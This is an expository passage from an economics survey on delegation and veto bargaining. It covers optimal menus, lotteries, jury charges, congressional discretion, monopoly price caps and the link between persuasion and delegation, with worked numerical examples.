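The model also assumes that the customer can judge every product she sees. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, study a responder who may be unable to judge what she is offered. In their main example, a proposer privately sees eight policies and how much each would benefit either side, then proposes one. On average a policy is good for both sides. The responder can evaluate the proposal with probability one in four, and the proposer doesn't know whether she can. About 84 per cent of his proposals would benefit both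 sides, but only 34 per cent pass. A responder who can't evaluate a proposal usually rejects it, because the proposer may have chosen it at her expense.

A menu can help both sides here too, as long as it includes enough of the policies available to the proposer. A narrow menu can make agreement less likely than a single proposal would. The argument that adding better products to a single offer can only help the salesperson therefore depends on the customer understanding the products.

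### When a range is the best menu

Menus that run from some floor *c* up to 1 lie between full delegation and no compromise. For example, if customers' ideal products *v* have density 2*v* and the salesperson has quadratic loss, his best choice is to show everything from 0.5 up. His expected loss is then 0.161, compared with 0.167 if he shows everything and 0.250 if he shows only product 1. If his loss were linear, he would show the same customers only product 1.

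To find the best floor, consider what happens when he raises it slightly. Customers with *v* between *c*/2 and *c* buy the product at the floor, so they now buy something slightly better. Customers just above *c*/2, who were only barely willing to buy, leave. With linear loss, the two effects balance when

*F*(*c*) − *F*(*c*/2) = (*c*/2) *f*(*c*/2).

In other words, the average density between *c*/2 and *c* must equal the density at *c*/2.

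Suppose the density of customers' ideals rises linearly from zero at 0 to a peak at 0.3, then falls linearly to zero at 1. With linear loss, the best floor is about 0.52. About 22 per cent of customers leave, 44 per cent buy the product at the floor, and a third get their ideal. Their leaving is wasteful, since a customer with an ideal of 0.2 and the salesperson would both have preferred a sale of 0.2 to no sale. The salesperson accepts this because he can't offer her 0.2 without also offering it to people who would otherwise have bought 0.52.

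If the proposer knew that a customer's ideal was 0.3, he would offer her 0.6. When he is unsure of her ideal, he starts lower. Kartik and colleagues show that if the density of her ideal has a single peak between 0 and 1/2, the best floor (the lowest option he offers) is less than twice the peak.

They prove that some range of this kind is the best possible menu if the proposer's loss is linear, quadratic or a mixture of the two, and the density is *log-concave*, meaning that its proportional rate of growth never increases as *v* rises. The density therefore can't rise again once it has fallen. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions satisfy this condition. If the loss is linear, the density only needs to have a single peak.

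A single peak helps because the salesperson wants to remove products where the density is rising and keep them where it is falling. If the density rises and then falls, the salesperson removes products at the bottom and keeps those at the top, which leaves a range.

If the density falls and then rises, the salesperson wants to do the opposite and leave a gap in the middle. Suppose the customers are mostly bargain hunters or enthusiasts, with a density that falls in a straight line from 2 at *v* = 0 to zero at *v* = 1/2, then climbs in a straight line back to 2 at *v* = 1. With linear loss, he should show only product 1 and the cheap products up to about 0.23. The average quality he sells is then 0.55, compared with at most 0.50 from any range that runs up to 1. The cheap products bring in bargain hunters who would otherwise leave, and the gap stops most of the enthusiasts from choosing something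 in the middle.

A president might be either a firm opponent or a firm supporter of a bill, with little chance of anything in between. Cases like this are plausible enough that the best menu shouldn't be assumed to be a range. Results about the amount of discretion apply less clearly here, because menus with gaps often can't be ranked by how much discretion they give.

### Lotteries

The salesperson could also offer a product of uncertain quality. In a political example from Kartik and colleagues, a president nominating a judge may choose someone with a long record of published opinions or a short one. Senators who confirm a nominee with a short record are accepting a lottery over ideologies.

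A lottery can be useful because it attracts fewer customers than a sure option with the same average. Suppose the salesperson has linear loss and the density rises everywhere except between 0.45 and 0.55, where it falls slightly. If he shows only product 1, customers above 1/2 buy it and those below leave. Between 0.45 and 0.55, more customers are below 1/2 than above, so he would gain by selling product 0.5 to them alone. But if he shows product 0.5, everyone from 0.25 to 0.75 will choose it. More customers in this wider range are above 1/2 than below, so he loses overall. Without lotteries, he does best by showing only product 1.

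Now suppose he adds a sealed box that contains product 0.1 with probability 5/9 and product 1 with probability 4/9, and the customer pays the normal price of whatever is inside. The box's average quality is 0.5. Customers between 0.45 and 0.55 choose the box, while those below 0.45 prefer to leave and those above 0.55 prefer to buy product 1 outright. The box therefore attracts exactly the customers he wants, and his average rises.

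It matters that the customer can't change her mind after opening the box. A customer at 0.47 would rather leave if she finds product 1 inside, because 1 is slightly further from her ideal than 0. An ordinary menu doesn't have this problem, since she knows what she will get when she chooses.

The lottery only serves to keep other customers away, so the salesperson doesn't need it when the best ordinary menu already sorts customers well enough. Kartik and colleagues show that this holds under all the conditions given above for full delegation, no compromise and ranges. Their proof replaces each lottery with its average. A proposer with concave utility likes the average at least as much as the lottery, but the average may attract the wrong customers, as product 0.5 did. They therefore consider an easier problem, in which he can fall short of satisfying the customers' incentives but suffers a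 penalty, scaled by κ, for the shortfall. He can do at least as well in this problem as with any lottery, so if an ordinary menu is its best solution, no lottery can beat that menu.

Allowing lotteries also simplifies the mathematics. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains that a blend of the outcomes of two ordinary menus usually cannot be produced by any ordinary menu, whereas with lotteries the possible schemes form a convex set. One can then look for the best scheme among those that are not blends of others. *Extreme Points in Multi-Dimensional Screening* (Lahr and Niemeyer, 2024) gives a manageable description of these schemes when preferences differ along one line, for both delegation and veto bargaining. This simplification helps less when veto holders differ in several ways at once, such as a customer's taste for both quality and size. The paper shows that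 the schemes then come arbitrarily close to every member of a large class, so there is no short list of menus to check.

*Delegation without Priors* (2026) gives a different reason to randomise. It shows that a principal who delegates to an expert, with no idea how likely the different states are, should draw the expert's menu at random if he wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. This reason doesn't apply to the salesperson, because he has beliefs about his customers.

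### Lesser charges in a criminal trial

A prosecutor choosing which charges to put to a jury faces the same problem as the salesperson. The status quo is acquittal, 1 is the most serious charge the case can support, and *v* is the penalty the jury thinks right. Kartik and colleagues assume that the prosecutor wants the heaviest penalty he can get, and that the jury convicts on the available charge closest to *v*, or acquits if acquittal is closer.

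Alabama's death penalty statute once ruled out a compromise by prohibiting the judge from letting the jury convict on a lesser offence, according to the judgment in *Beck v. Alabama* (1980), published on Justia. In a case of robbery with intentional killing, the jury could not choose felony murder. It had to either acquit or convict of the capital crime, which carried a compulsory death sentence. In the model, a jury at 0.6 then convicts and a jury at 0.4 acquits. The Supreme Court was worried about juries like the one at 0.6, reasoning that removing the middle option makes an unjustified capital conviction more likely when the defendant is clearly guilty of something serious.

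The usual American rule, the doctrine of *lesser-included offences*, works in the opposite direction. It lets a jury convict on a less serious offence contained in the charge, even if the prosecutor never brought that lesser charge. A jury in a murder trial, for instance, can convict of manslaughter. If the prosecutor brings the most serious charge, the jury can choose any penalty from 0 to 1, so the doctrine imposes full delegation.

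The doctrine can only restrict a prosecutor who could otherwise choose any set of charges. On average, it neither hurts him nor helps the defendant if the prosecutor would have offered the full range anyway, either because severe juries are rarer than lenient ones or because he is very averse to the risk of an acquittal.

The effect may reverse if the prosecutor could otherwise bring only one charge. With linear loss and the falling density used earlier, he would choose a charge of 2/3 and get an average penalty of 0.296, which the doctrine raises to 0.333. With the rising density, he would bring the maximum charge and get an average of 0.750, which the doctrine lowers to 0.667. A rule that seems to protect defendants by giving juries a milder option therefore raises the average penalty when most juries are inclined to be lenient, because many of them would have acquitted if given only one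 charge.

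## Why does a better aligned veto holder get less discretion?

A proposer who offers a range of actions up to his own ideal of 1 only has to choose the floor *c*. A higher floor gets him a better action if the veto holder accepts, but makes her more likely to veto. The more he expects her to agree with him, the less he worries about a veto, so he sets a higher floor and she gets less discretion.

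### The best floor

With a floor of *c*, a veto holder vetoes if her ideal *v* is below *c*/2, takes *c* if it is between *c*/2 and *c*, and otherwise takes *v*, or 1 if *v* is above 1. Kartik and colleagues write the proposer's expected utility as

W(*c*) = *u*(0)*F*(*c*/2) + *u*(*c*)[*F*(*c*) − *F*(*c*/2)] + ∫ *u*(*v*)*f*(*v*) d*v* + *u*(1)[1 − *F*(1)],

where the integral runs from *c* to 1.

The condition for the best floor under linear loss extends to any concave utility. If he raises the floor by a small amount *d*, he gains *u*′(*c*)*d* from each veto holder who takes the floor, and the probability of meeting one is *F*(*c*) − *F*(*c*/2). But the cutoff for a veto rises by *d*/2, so a further *f*(*c*/2)*d*/2 of veto holders refuse, and each of them costs him *u*(*c*) − *u*(0). Unless the best floor is 0 or 1, the gain and the loss must balance there. Multiplying both by 2/*d* gives

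2*u*′(*c*)[*F*(*c*) − *F*(*c*/2)] = *f*(*c*/2)[*u*(*c*) − *u*(0)].

The left side of the condition is his gain from veto holders who will accept a higher floor, and the right side is his loss from those who were already close to vetoing. Veto holders above *c* don't appear in the condition because they get their ideal both before and after the change.

For example, suppose the density is 2*v*, he has quadratic loss, and he considers raising the floor from 0.50 to 0.51. He gains about 0.01 from each of the roughly 19 per cent of veto holders who take the floor, a total of 0.0019. The cutoff moves from 0.25 to 0.255, so another 0.25 per cent of veto holders veto. He loses 0.75 on each, also a total of 0.0019. The gain equals the loss, so 0.5 is the best floor.

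Now suppose the density is 3*v*², which puts more weight on high ideals. Fewer veto holders take the floor of 0.5, because more of them want something higher, so his gain from raising it falls to 0.0011. But the number on the verge of a veto falls by a larger proportion, and his loss is only 0.0007. He should therefore raise the floor.

### Four levels of alignment

These two densities belong to a family in which *F*(*v*) = *v*ⁿ for ideals between 0 and 1. Each increase in *n* is a likelihood-ratio shift towards the proposer. The examples in this family are not from the paper by Kartik and colleagues, but they follow from the condition above. With quadratic loss, the best floor is

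*c* = (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 − 2*n*) / (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 − *n*).

| *n* | Best floor | Chance of a veto | Chance that she gets her ideal | His expected loss with the best floor | His expected loss with full delegation | His expected loss if he offers only 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 6.2% | 75% | 0.161 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 4.8% | 62% | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
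| 4 | 0.85 | 3.2% | 49% | 0.047 | 0.067 | 0.063 |

These figures compare only ranges, but since the densities are log-concave and the loss is quadratic, no other kind of menu would do better.

At *n* = 1 the proposer gives the veto holder everything between the status quo and his own ideal. At *n* = 4 he permits less than a sixth of that range. Her average distance from her own ideal rises from 0 at *n* = 1 to 0.03, 0.06 and 0.08, even though she is more and more likely to want something close to what he wants. (For much larger *n* it falls again, since nearly every veto holder then wants almost exactly 1.)

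A veto holder whose ideal is 0.4 gets exactly that if the proposer's beliefs are those for *n* = 1. At *n* = 2 she accepts 0.5, and at *n* = 3 she accepts 0.73, which is only slightly better for her than the status quo. At *n* = 4 she vetoes. Her preferences are the same in all four cases, so she does worse only because the proposer is more optimistic about her alignment. A veto holder therefore has a reason to seem harder to please than she is, which matters once she can talk to the proposer.

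As alignment improves, the chance of a veto first rises and then falls. At *n* = 1 there are no vetoes, because the proposer concedes everything. At *n* = 2 the veto holder is better aligned, but the proposer takes more risk with his offers, and she vetoes about one in sixteen. Frequent vetoes are therefore a poor sign of disagreement when the proposer can adjust his offers.

The table also shows that with a moderately aligned veto holder (*n* = 2), the proposer's loss under full delegation is only 3 per cent higher than under the best floor. With a closely aligned one (*n* = 4), it is over 40 per cent higher, and he would do better to offer only 1 than to delegate fully.

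### The general result

Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021) prove in *Online Appendices for Delegation in Veto Bargaining* that when the proposer chooses among ranges that run up to 1, a likelihood-ratio shift towards him raises the best floor or leaves it unchanged. It stays unchanged, for instance, if he already offers only 1. The proof rests on comparing any two floors.

Raising the floor from 0.5 to 0.6 hurts the proposer if the veto holder's ideal is between 0.25 and 0.3, because she would accept 0.5 but veto 0.6. If her ideal is between 0.3 and 0.6, the higher floor gets him a better action. A veto holder with any other ideal does the same under both floors. All the ideals at which the higher floor hurts him are therefore below all the ideals at which it helps.

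A likelihood-ratio shift therefore gives more weight to the cases where the higher floor helps, relative to those where it hurts. If a floor of 0.6 was at least as good for him as 0.5 before the shift, it is better afterwards. The same is true of any other pair of floors, so the shift can't make him want a lower one.

This argument assumes only that he prefers higher actions up to 1. It doesn't depend on how risk-averse he is or on whether a range is the best possible menu, so it also covers a proposer who uses ranges just because they are simple.

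A small change in the proposer's beliefs about the veto holder can abruptly change how much discretion he gives her. Suppose he has linear loss and thinks *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Every floor then gives him an average action of 0.5, so he is indifferent among them. If the density instead rises linearly from 0.9 at 0 to 1.1 at 1, he should offer only 1. If it tilts the other way, he should permit everything. With the upward tilt, the choice between offering only 1 and offering the full range matters far more to her than to him. Offering only 1 raises his average action by less than 0.01, but leaves her an average of 0.25 away from her ideal, which she could have chosen exactly from the full range.

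### Which kinds of agreement count?

The floor doesn't affect what a veto holder does if his ideal lies outside the range from 0 to 1, so the best floor depends only on the relative probabilities of ideals within that range. Suppose the proposer learns that the chance of a negative ideal is 10 per cent instead of 50, with the other 40 percentage points spread proportionally over the values between 0 and 1. He should offer the same range as before. He now expects fewer vetoes, but the vetoes he no longer expects would have happened under any floor.

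More agreement can even call for more discretion if it isn't a likelihood-ratio shift. Suppose the veto holder's ideal is 0.05, 0.3 or 0.8, with probabilities of 45, 5 and 50 per cent, and the proposer has linear loss. He does best by offering only action 1, which she accepts if her ideal is 0.8, so the average outcome is 0.5. With a floor of 0.6, she would also accept if her ideal were 0.3, but that has only a 5 per cent chance, and if her ideal were 0.8 she would choose 0.8 instead of 1. The average outcome would fall to 0.43.

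Now suppose most of the near-opponents soften, so that the probabilities become 5, 45 and 50 per cent. The veto holder is now at least as likely as before to lie above any given point, so the distribution has shifted upwards in the usual sense. But a floor of 0.6 now gives an average of 0.67, so the proposer should lower the floor from 1 to 0.6. A compromise can now win over the veto holders who softened, which it could not do before. The likelihood-ratio condition fails because the odds of 0.8 against 0.3 have fallen from 10:1 to 10:9.

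Kartik and colleagues report that such reversals are possible even under two stricter conditions, hazard-rate dominance and reversed hazard-rate dominance. The example above, which is not theirs, satisfies the second. So the claim that better aligned veto holders get less discretion is too broad. It holds when people who could be won over with a compromise become people who need none. It can fail when people who would have refused any worthwhile offer become open to a compromise, because the proposer may then have a reason to offer one.

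### A more cautious proposer

A higher floor makes the proposer's worst outcome, the status quo, more likely. Kartik and colleagues show, again comparing only ranges, that a more risk-averse proposer therefore sets a lower floor.

The effect can be large. Suppose the density is 2*v* and the proposer's loss is a mixture of linear and quadratic loss, with weight γ on the quadratic part. The best floor is then *c* = (1 + γ)/(4γ), capped at 1. The floor is 0.5 with purely quadratic loss and 0.75 with equal weights. When γ is one third or less, the proposer offers only 1.

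A firm can change this attitude through its commission schedule. If the schedule becomes more concave, so that the first increases in quality earn the salesperson relatively more and the last ones relatively less, losing a sale becomes worse for him compared with selling a slightly worse product. He will then show customers a larger set of products.

Risk aversion also complicates comparisons between proposers. The best floor is 0.73 for a proposer with quadratic loss who faces the more favourable density 3*v*², while a proposer with linear loss who faces the less favourable density 2*v* offers only 1. The better aligned veto holder gets more discretion in this case because her proposer is more risk-averse. To see the effect of alignment in practice, we would have to compare veto holders who face the same proposer, or at least proposers with similar attitudes to risk.

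### A less certain proposer

A proposer may know one veto holder's ideal much more precisely than another's, even if the two have the same average ideal. In Kartik and colleagues' examples with normal distributions, a lower variance means less discretion. As the variance goes to zero, the best floor approaches the offer the proposer would make if he knew the veto holder's ideal. For a mean of 0.45, that offer is 0.9.

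With quadratic loss, their condition gives these approximate floors for a mean of 0.45:

| Standard deviation of *v* | Best floor |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

The proposer stays well below 0.9 even when he knows the veto holder's ideal to within a few hundredths, because about half of the possible veto holders would refuse exactly 0.9, and nearly all of them would accept after a small concession. As his uncertainty grows, he has to concede more to avoid vetoes, and at a standard deviation of 0.5 he permits everything.

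With normal distributions, a veto holder can get less discretion because the proposer knows her preferences better, even if he expects her to agree with him no more closely than before. The word "trust" is therefore ambiguous, since it could mean either that he expects her to agree with him or that he knows what she wants.

Kartik and colleagues have no general result about variance, and its effect can change direction with other distributions. If the proposer knows that *v* is 0.4, he offers 0.8. Suppose he thinks instead that *v* is either 0.05 or 0.75, with equal probability. The average is still 0.4, but with linear loss his best range is now the single action 1. A veto holder at 0.05 would accept so little that he does better with the toughest offer, which only a veto holder at 0.75 would accept. Uncertainty leads him to compromise when many of the possible veto holders would narrowly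 reject a tough offer, as under a normal distribution with a mean of 0.45.

### A better status quo

Kartik and colleagues find that a status quo closer to the proposer's ideal can lead him to give either more or less discretion. A veto then hurts him less, so he has less reason to give discretion to avoid one. But the veto holder may also find such a status quo more attractive, which makes her readier to use her veto and gives him a reason to offer more discretion.

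Suppose the proposer has linear loss and the density of *v* rises linearly from zero at 0 to a peak at 0.8, then falls linearly to zero at 1. With the status quo at 0, he should offer only 1. If the status quo moves to 0.8, the density falls from there to his ideal of 1, so he should permit everything from 0.8 to 1. The veto holder has more discretion, although the two sides have less to bargain over.

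If the density had been falling everywhere between 0 and 1, he would have permitted everything above the status quo in both cases, so moving the status quo from 0 to 0.8 would have shrunk the menu from [0, 1] to [0.8, 1]. The effect of the status quo therefore depends on the shape of his beliefs, even when the density has a single peak and he has the simplest possible attitude to risk.

### What differs from Holmström's model

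The other side's private information changes what the principal wants in Holmström's model (*state-dependent* preferences) but not in the veto model (*state-independent* preferences). State-independence removes the usual reason for discretion. If the veto holder had no veto, the proposer would order 1 and leave her no choice, however well aligned she was.

Better alignment reduces the harm from discretion in the expertise model, but reduces the benefit in the veto model. In the expertise model, discretion hurts the principal when the agent goes further than he would like. A smaller bias reduces this harm, while he still benefits from what she knows, so he raises the cap (to 1 − *b* in the uniform case). In the veto model, discretion hurts the proposer when a veto holder who would have accepted a tougher offer takes a milder one, and helps him when the milder offer prevents a veto. If she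 is likely to want something close to 1, milder options prevent few vetoes, and he still loses something each time she picks one unnecessarily.

The result also appears in a simpler form when the proposer knows *v*. He offers 0.4 to a veto holder at 0.2 and 0.9 to one at 0.45, so the closer one faces the tougher demand. When he is uncertain about *v*, he offers a range instead, and the bottom of the range behaves much like the single offer.

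Both theorems compare only ranges and let the principal choose the range, so neither feature explains why their results are opposite. Their different definitions of alignment don't explain it either, because closer veto holders face tougher offers even when the proposer knows their ideals.

### Shops, juries and Congress

In the shop, the result means that a salesperson should show fewer products to customers who are more likely to want expensive ones, leaving out the cheaper products. Kartik and colleagues give the example of wealthier customers, whose ideals are assumed to be higher in the likelihood-ratio sense. In their slides, they similarly advise prosecutors to include lesser charges when a jury is harder to convince.

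This prediction conflicts with an established one about Congress and the president. Using the reasoning of the expertise model, the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran argued in the 1990s that Congress gives the executive less discretion when their preferences diverge. If the president's veto were the only reason to grant discretion, Congress should instead give more discretion to a president who is less likely to agree with it.

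Kartik and colleagues illustrate this with the funding of the Iraq war in 2007. The Democratic-controlled Congress passed a bill that set an April 2008 deadline for American troops to withdraw. President George W. Bush vetoed it, and Congress lacked the votes to override him. The act that became law in May 2007 replaced the deadline with vague measures of progress, which left the decision largely to the president.

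The episode supports part of the theory. By passing the earlier bill, Congress had shown that it preferred a tight deadline even after allowing for anything the president knew about the war. It gave him more room because he could block the money. But the episode doesn't show what Congress would have offered a president who was more likely to agree, which is the comparison the theorem makes. Congress also took two bills to reach the result, whereas the proposer in the model commits to one menu.

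Kartik and colleagues themselves point out a further weakness in evidence from the text of laws. Congress can give a president discretion by writing a flexible law, or by consulting him beforehand and passing whichever of several strict versions he prefers. The two methods are equivalent in the model, but a researcher who counted only the choices left open in the final text would record discretion only under the flexible law, even if the president had picked the same policy from the same set of options in both cases.

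## What if the veto holder is also an expert?

A president who can veto a spending bill usually also knows more than Congress does about what the money would achieve. If the two sides become better aligned, the expertise model calls for more discretion and the veto model for less, so the net effect depends on what exactly has changed between them. (Craig Volden's model, in which the expert and the veto holder can be different people, belongs with third-party vetoes.)

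### One model with both reasons

The veto model needs only one change to include expertise. The status quo is still 0 and the veto holder's ideal is still *v*, between 0 and 1, but the proposer's ideal is now 1 − λ + λ*v* instead of 1. λ measures how closely he wants the action to follow what she knows. At λ = 0 he wants 1 whatever she knows, as in the pure veto model, and at λ = 1 he wants exactly what she wants. At λ = 0.5, if her ideal is 0.4, his is 0.7. This example, which does not come from the literature, assumes quadratic losses and compares only menus that run from a floor *c* up to 1.

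The same λ can describe a proposer who is unsure of the veto holder's motives. Suppose she wants to spend less than he does, and he can't tell whether she has seen evidence of waste or just dislikes the programme. With quadratic loss, his choice of menu depends only on his best guess at the right action. If learning that her ideal was 0.1 higher would lead him to raise that guess by 0.05, λ is 0.5.

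His loss from an action *a* splits into three parts:

(1 − λ + λ*v* − *a*)² = (1 − λ)(1 − *a*)² + λ(*v* − *a*)² − λ(1 − λ)(1 − *v*)²

The first part is the loss of a proposer who always wants 1, and the second is the veto holder's loss. The last part does not depend on the action, so no menu affects it. The proposer therefore chooses the same menu as someone who always wants 1 but puts weight λ on her satisfaction. Lowering the floor can only help her, since it adds options and removes none, so a higher λ makes a lower floor more attractive to him whatever the distribution of *v*. If full delegation is best at λ = 0, it is also best at every higher λ, because it gives her everything she wants.

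To find the best floor, we again balance the gain from raising it against the loss:

2 ∫ (1 − λ + λ*v* − *c*) *f*(*v*) d*v* = ½ *f*(*c*/2)(1 − λ)*c*(2 − *c*)

The integral runs from *c*/2 to *c*. Unlike in the pure veto model, a higher floor can now hurt him even with veto holders who accept it, if he wants less than *c* from them. With *F*(*v*) = *v*ⁿ, the best floor is

*c* = 3(1 − λ)/(6 − 4λ) for *n* = 2, and *c* = 32(1 − λ)/(44 − 33λ) for *n* = 3.

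The table compares these with the floors he would set if she had the same information but no veto and had to choose from his menu.

| λ | *n* = 2, no veto | *n* = 2, with veto | *n* = 3, no veto | *n* = 3, with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

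Without a veto, this is Holmström's model with a floor instead of a cap. The distance between the two ideal points is (1 − λ)(1 − *v*), so a higher λ brings the parties closer in every state below *v* = 1, and the floor falls, as the ally principle requires. Adding the veto multiplies each of these floors by the pure veto threshold, which is 0.50 for *n* = 2 and 0.73 for *n* = 3, so expertise and the veto enter as separate factors. The directions of both effects are more general, but the exact multiplication is specific to this family of distributions with quadratic loss.

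The floor also matters less when he shares more of her information. For *n* = 2 and λ = 0.5, his expected loss is 0.0406 with the best floor and 0.0417 with full delegation. Keeping the floor of 0.50, which was best at λ = 0, would be no better for him than full delegation. Offering only 1 would triple his loss, to 0.125.

### Two ways to halve a disagreement

Moving from *n* = 2 to *n* = 3 raises the floor at every λ below 1. As in the pure veto model, the ideals at which a higher floor helps him are all above those at which it hurts him. For example, at λ = 0.8, raising the floor from 0.5 to 0.6 hurts him if her ideal is between 0.25 and about 0.44, either because she now vetoes or because the higher action is too high even for him. It helps him if her ideal is between about 0.44 and 0.6. This ordering holds for any pair of floors and any λ below 1, so a likelihood-ratio shift towards high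 ideals still never lowers the best floor.

Some of this narrowing would happen without a veto. At λ = 0.5, the no-veto floor rises from 0.75 at *n* = 2 to 0.80 at *n* = 3, because the people the floor binds now tend to have higher ideals, and he wants more from them. Holmström's result does not rule this out, since it concerns agents whose ideals are closer to the principal's in every state. Moving from *n* = 2 to *n* = 3 makes states with small gaps more common but does not change the gap in any state.

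Raising λ and raising *n* can reduce the average distance between the two sides' ideal points by the same amount but have opposite effects on discretion. At λ = 0 and *n* = 2, the average distance is 1/3. Raising λ to 0.5 halves it to 1/6 and lowers the floor from 0.50 to 0.375. Raising *n* to 5 instead also halves the distance, but raises the floor to 0.91. Greater alignment therefore widens the menu when the two sides come to respond to information in the same way, but narrows it when the veto holder's ideal simply becomes more likely to lie near the proposer's.

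Both kinds of alignment might well change together. When a president of the majority's party takes office, Congress may think the president's ideal is more likely to be close to its own, and may also trust reports from the president's agencies more. If *n* rises from 2 to 3 while λ rises from 0.5 to about 0.79, the two effects cancel and the floor stays at 0.375. A study could therefore find no relation between party unity and discretion even if both effects were strong.

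### A firm that can refuse to operate

Economists have studied richer versions of the mixed case, mostly to find the best menu or to learn how the right to refuse changes it, and less often to learn how discretion varies with alignment. The most developed application is monopoly regulation. A regulator decides which prices a firm may charge, but only the firm knows its costs. The regulator's preferences depend on what the firm knows, since a firm with high costs should charge more. Alonso and Matouschek treated this as a delegation problem and found conditions under which a price cap is best, but they assumed that the firm always operates. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, let the firm shut down whenever operating would lose money. They rule out taxes and subsidies, which regulators often lack the authority to use.

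If the regulator ignores the firm's right to close, the best cap is the price he would choose on average for the firms that charge the cap. This cap is always below marginal cost for the firms with the highest costs, because even a regulator who cares about profits as much as about consumers wants each firm's price to equal its marginal cost. He can raise the cap until every firm stays open, or accept that some will close, much as a proposer accepts some vetoes.

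A simple example, not from the paper, shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 customers would buy at a price of zero, and each extra penny drives one away. The firm's cost per customer is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 50 pence, it has no fixed cost, and the regulator counts profits and consumer benefits equally. Even a firm with the lowest cost would like to charge 55 pence, so every firm charges the cap. If firms could not close, the best cap would be 30 pence, the average cost, and the total benefit to the firm and its customers would average £24.50. If firms can close, half of them close at that cap, and the average falls to £15.75. Raising the cap to 50 pence keeps every firm open and gives an average of £22.50, the most any cap can achieve when firms can close.

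Amador and Bagwell find conditions under which a price cap, possibly with some firms closing, is the best menu. They pick the highest cost at which a firm should operate, find the best menu that keeps every firm with lower costs open, and then vary that cutoff. Under their conditions, the firm at the cutoff breaks even, so firms with higher costs choose to close and the regulator doesn't need to identify them.

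Whether any firm should close depends on demand and on the distribution of costs. When the conditions that make a cap optimal hold, the best cap keeps every firm open if the density of costs never falls as costs rise and each further unit of output adds no more to consumer surplus than the one before. Demand with constant elasticity satisfies the second condition. With linear demand, uniformly distributed costs, a positive fixed cost and equal weights on profits and consumer surplus, the regulator should let some high-cost firms close, unless a cap that kept them all open would be so low that every firm charged it.

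When every firm stays open, either because that is best or because the service is essential, the cap is higher than the one Alonso and Matouschek derived. The right to refuse therefore gives the firm more discretion, just as the veto lowers the floor in the λ example. But this result compares firms with and without that right, and the paper has no theorem on what happens when the regulator and the firm become better aligned.

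The paper's formulas imply that a regulator who gives more weight to profits sets the same cap, as long as the best policy still keeps every firm open. This regulator is more aligned with the firm, in that it wants prices closer to those the firm wants. But under this policy the cap is the price at which the highest-cost firm breaks even, and the weight on profits does not affect that price.

### Actions that the principal cannot remove

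A veto limits how far the principal can shrink the menu, since he can't remove the status quo. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019) study this limit in general form in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*. In their *balanced delegation* problem, the menu must always contain certain extreme actions, one of which can represent a refusal to take part. The principal's preferences may or may not depend on the agent's information. Kartik and colleagues note that their own veto model fits this framework.

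The main theorem is that every such problem is equivalent to one in which the principal controls information instead of actions. In this second problem, the agent may do anything she likes, but the principal decides whether to reveal a fact exactly or lump neighbouring values together, as a school does when it reports grades instead of marks. Forbidding a range of actions in the first problem corresponds to lumping together a range of values in the second.

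To see why, suppose a cautious inspector wants people to eat out as little as possible. The inspector rates restaurants whose cleanliness is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, giving a single "fail" grade to every restaurant below 0.6 and publishing exact scores above that. A diner eats at a restaurant if she expects its cleanliness to be at least *v*. Failed restaurants have an average cleanliness of 0.3, so a diner with a standard of 0.2 eats everywhere, one with a standard of 0.4 eats only at restaurants above 0.6, and one with a standard of 0.7 eats only at those above 0.7.

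The lowest scores the three diners accept are 0, 0.6 and 0.7. Veto holders with the same three ideals choose the same values when the proposer sets a floor of 0.6. The diner who eats everywhere corresponds to the veto holder who insists on the status quo. The inspector can't stop her from eating everywhere, because she is free to ignore his grades.

The result about ex-ante alignment carries over too. If diners are likely to have high standards, closer to what the inspector would like, he should set a higher pass mark. This groups more restaurants together under "fail", so a public more inclined to agree with him gets less information.

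Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk prove that the principal ranks all menus in a delegation problem exactly as he ranks the corresponding grading schemes in a persuasion problem. This lets them solve delegation problems with results about persuasion. For a monopoly with linear demand and a single-peaked cost distribution, they find that the best policy is a price cap and that the option to exit raises the cap. Amador and Bagwell, who also allowed for fixed costs, reached the same conclusion about the exit option by a different method. This conclusion describes the effect of the exit option, and the equivalence does not imply anything about whether better alignment means more discretion.

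The 2019 version covers only menus of definite actions. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2025), the published version, extends the equivalence to lotteries, provided that agents with higher ideals get higher outcomes. This condition isn't needed in the linear case, which in delegation requires the two parties' utilities to have the same curvature in the action. The λ example meets that requirement because both losses are quadratic. Kartik and colleagues instead analyse the veto problem directly, which lets them handle a proposer whose attitude to risk differs from the veto holder's.

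### Better alternatives elsewhere

In the veto model, everyone who refuses gets the same status quo. But often the agent can choose among several alternatives, and her preference among them depends on what she knows or wants. Augias and Uhe (2025) study such an agent in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* and show that if her bias is constant and the density of her private information is log-concave, better outside options lead the principal to give her more discretion.

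In the uniform expertise model, an agent with a bias of 0.2 normally faces a cap of 0.8. Suppose she can appeal to a higher authority and obtain an action of 1 whenever she likes. The cap then rules out only the actions between 0.8 and 1. In the uniform case such a gap never helps the principal, so he should permit everything up to 1.

The paper's title refers to the mathematics behind the general result. In the shop example, a customer of type *v* gains *va* − *a*²/2 from product *a*. For a given product, this gain rises in a straight line with *v*. A customer picks the product on the menu with the highest gain, so the graph of her best gain against *v* is the highest of several lines, which makes it convex. Its slope at each point is the quality she buys. The graph can't rise above *v*²/2, her gain from her ideal product, or fall below what she would get elsewhere. A new rival shop raises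 the lower limit. Choosing a menu (possibly with lotteries) amounts to choosing a convex curve between the two limits, and Augias and Uhe describe which curves can be optimal.

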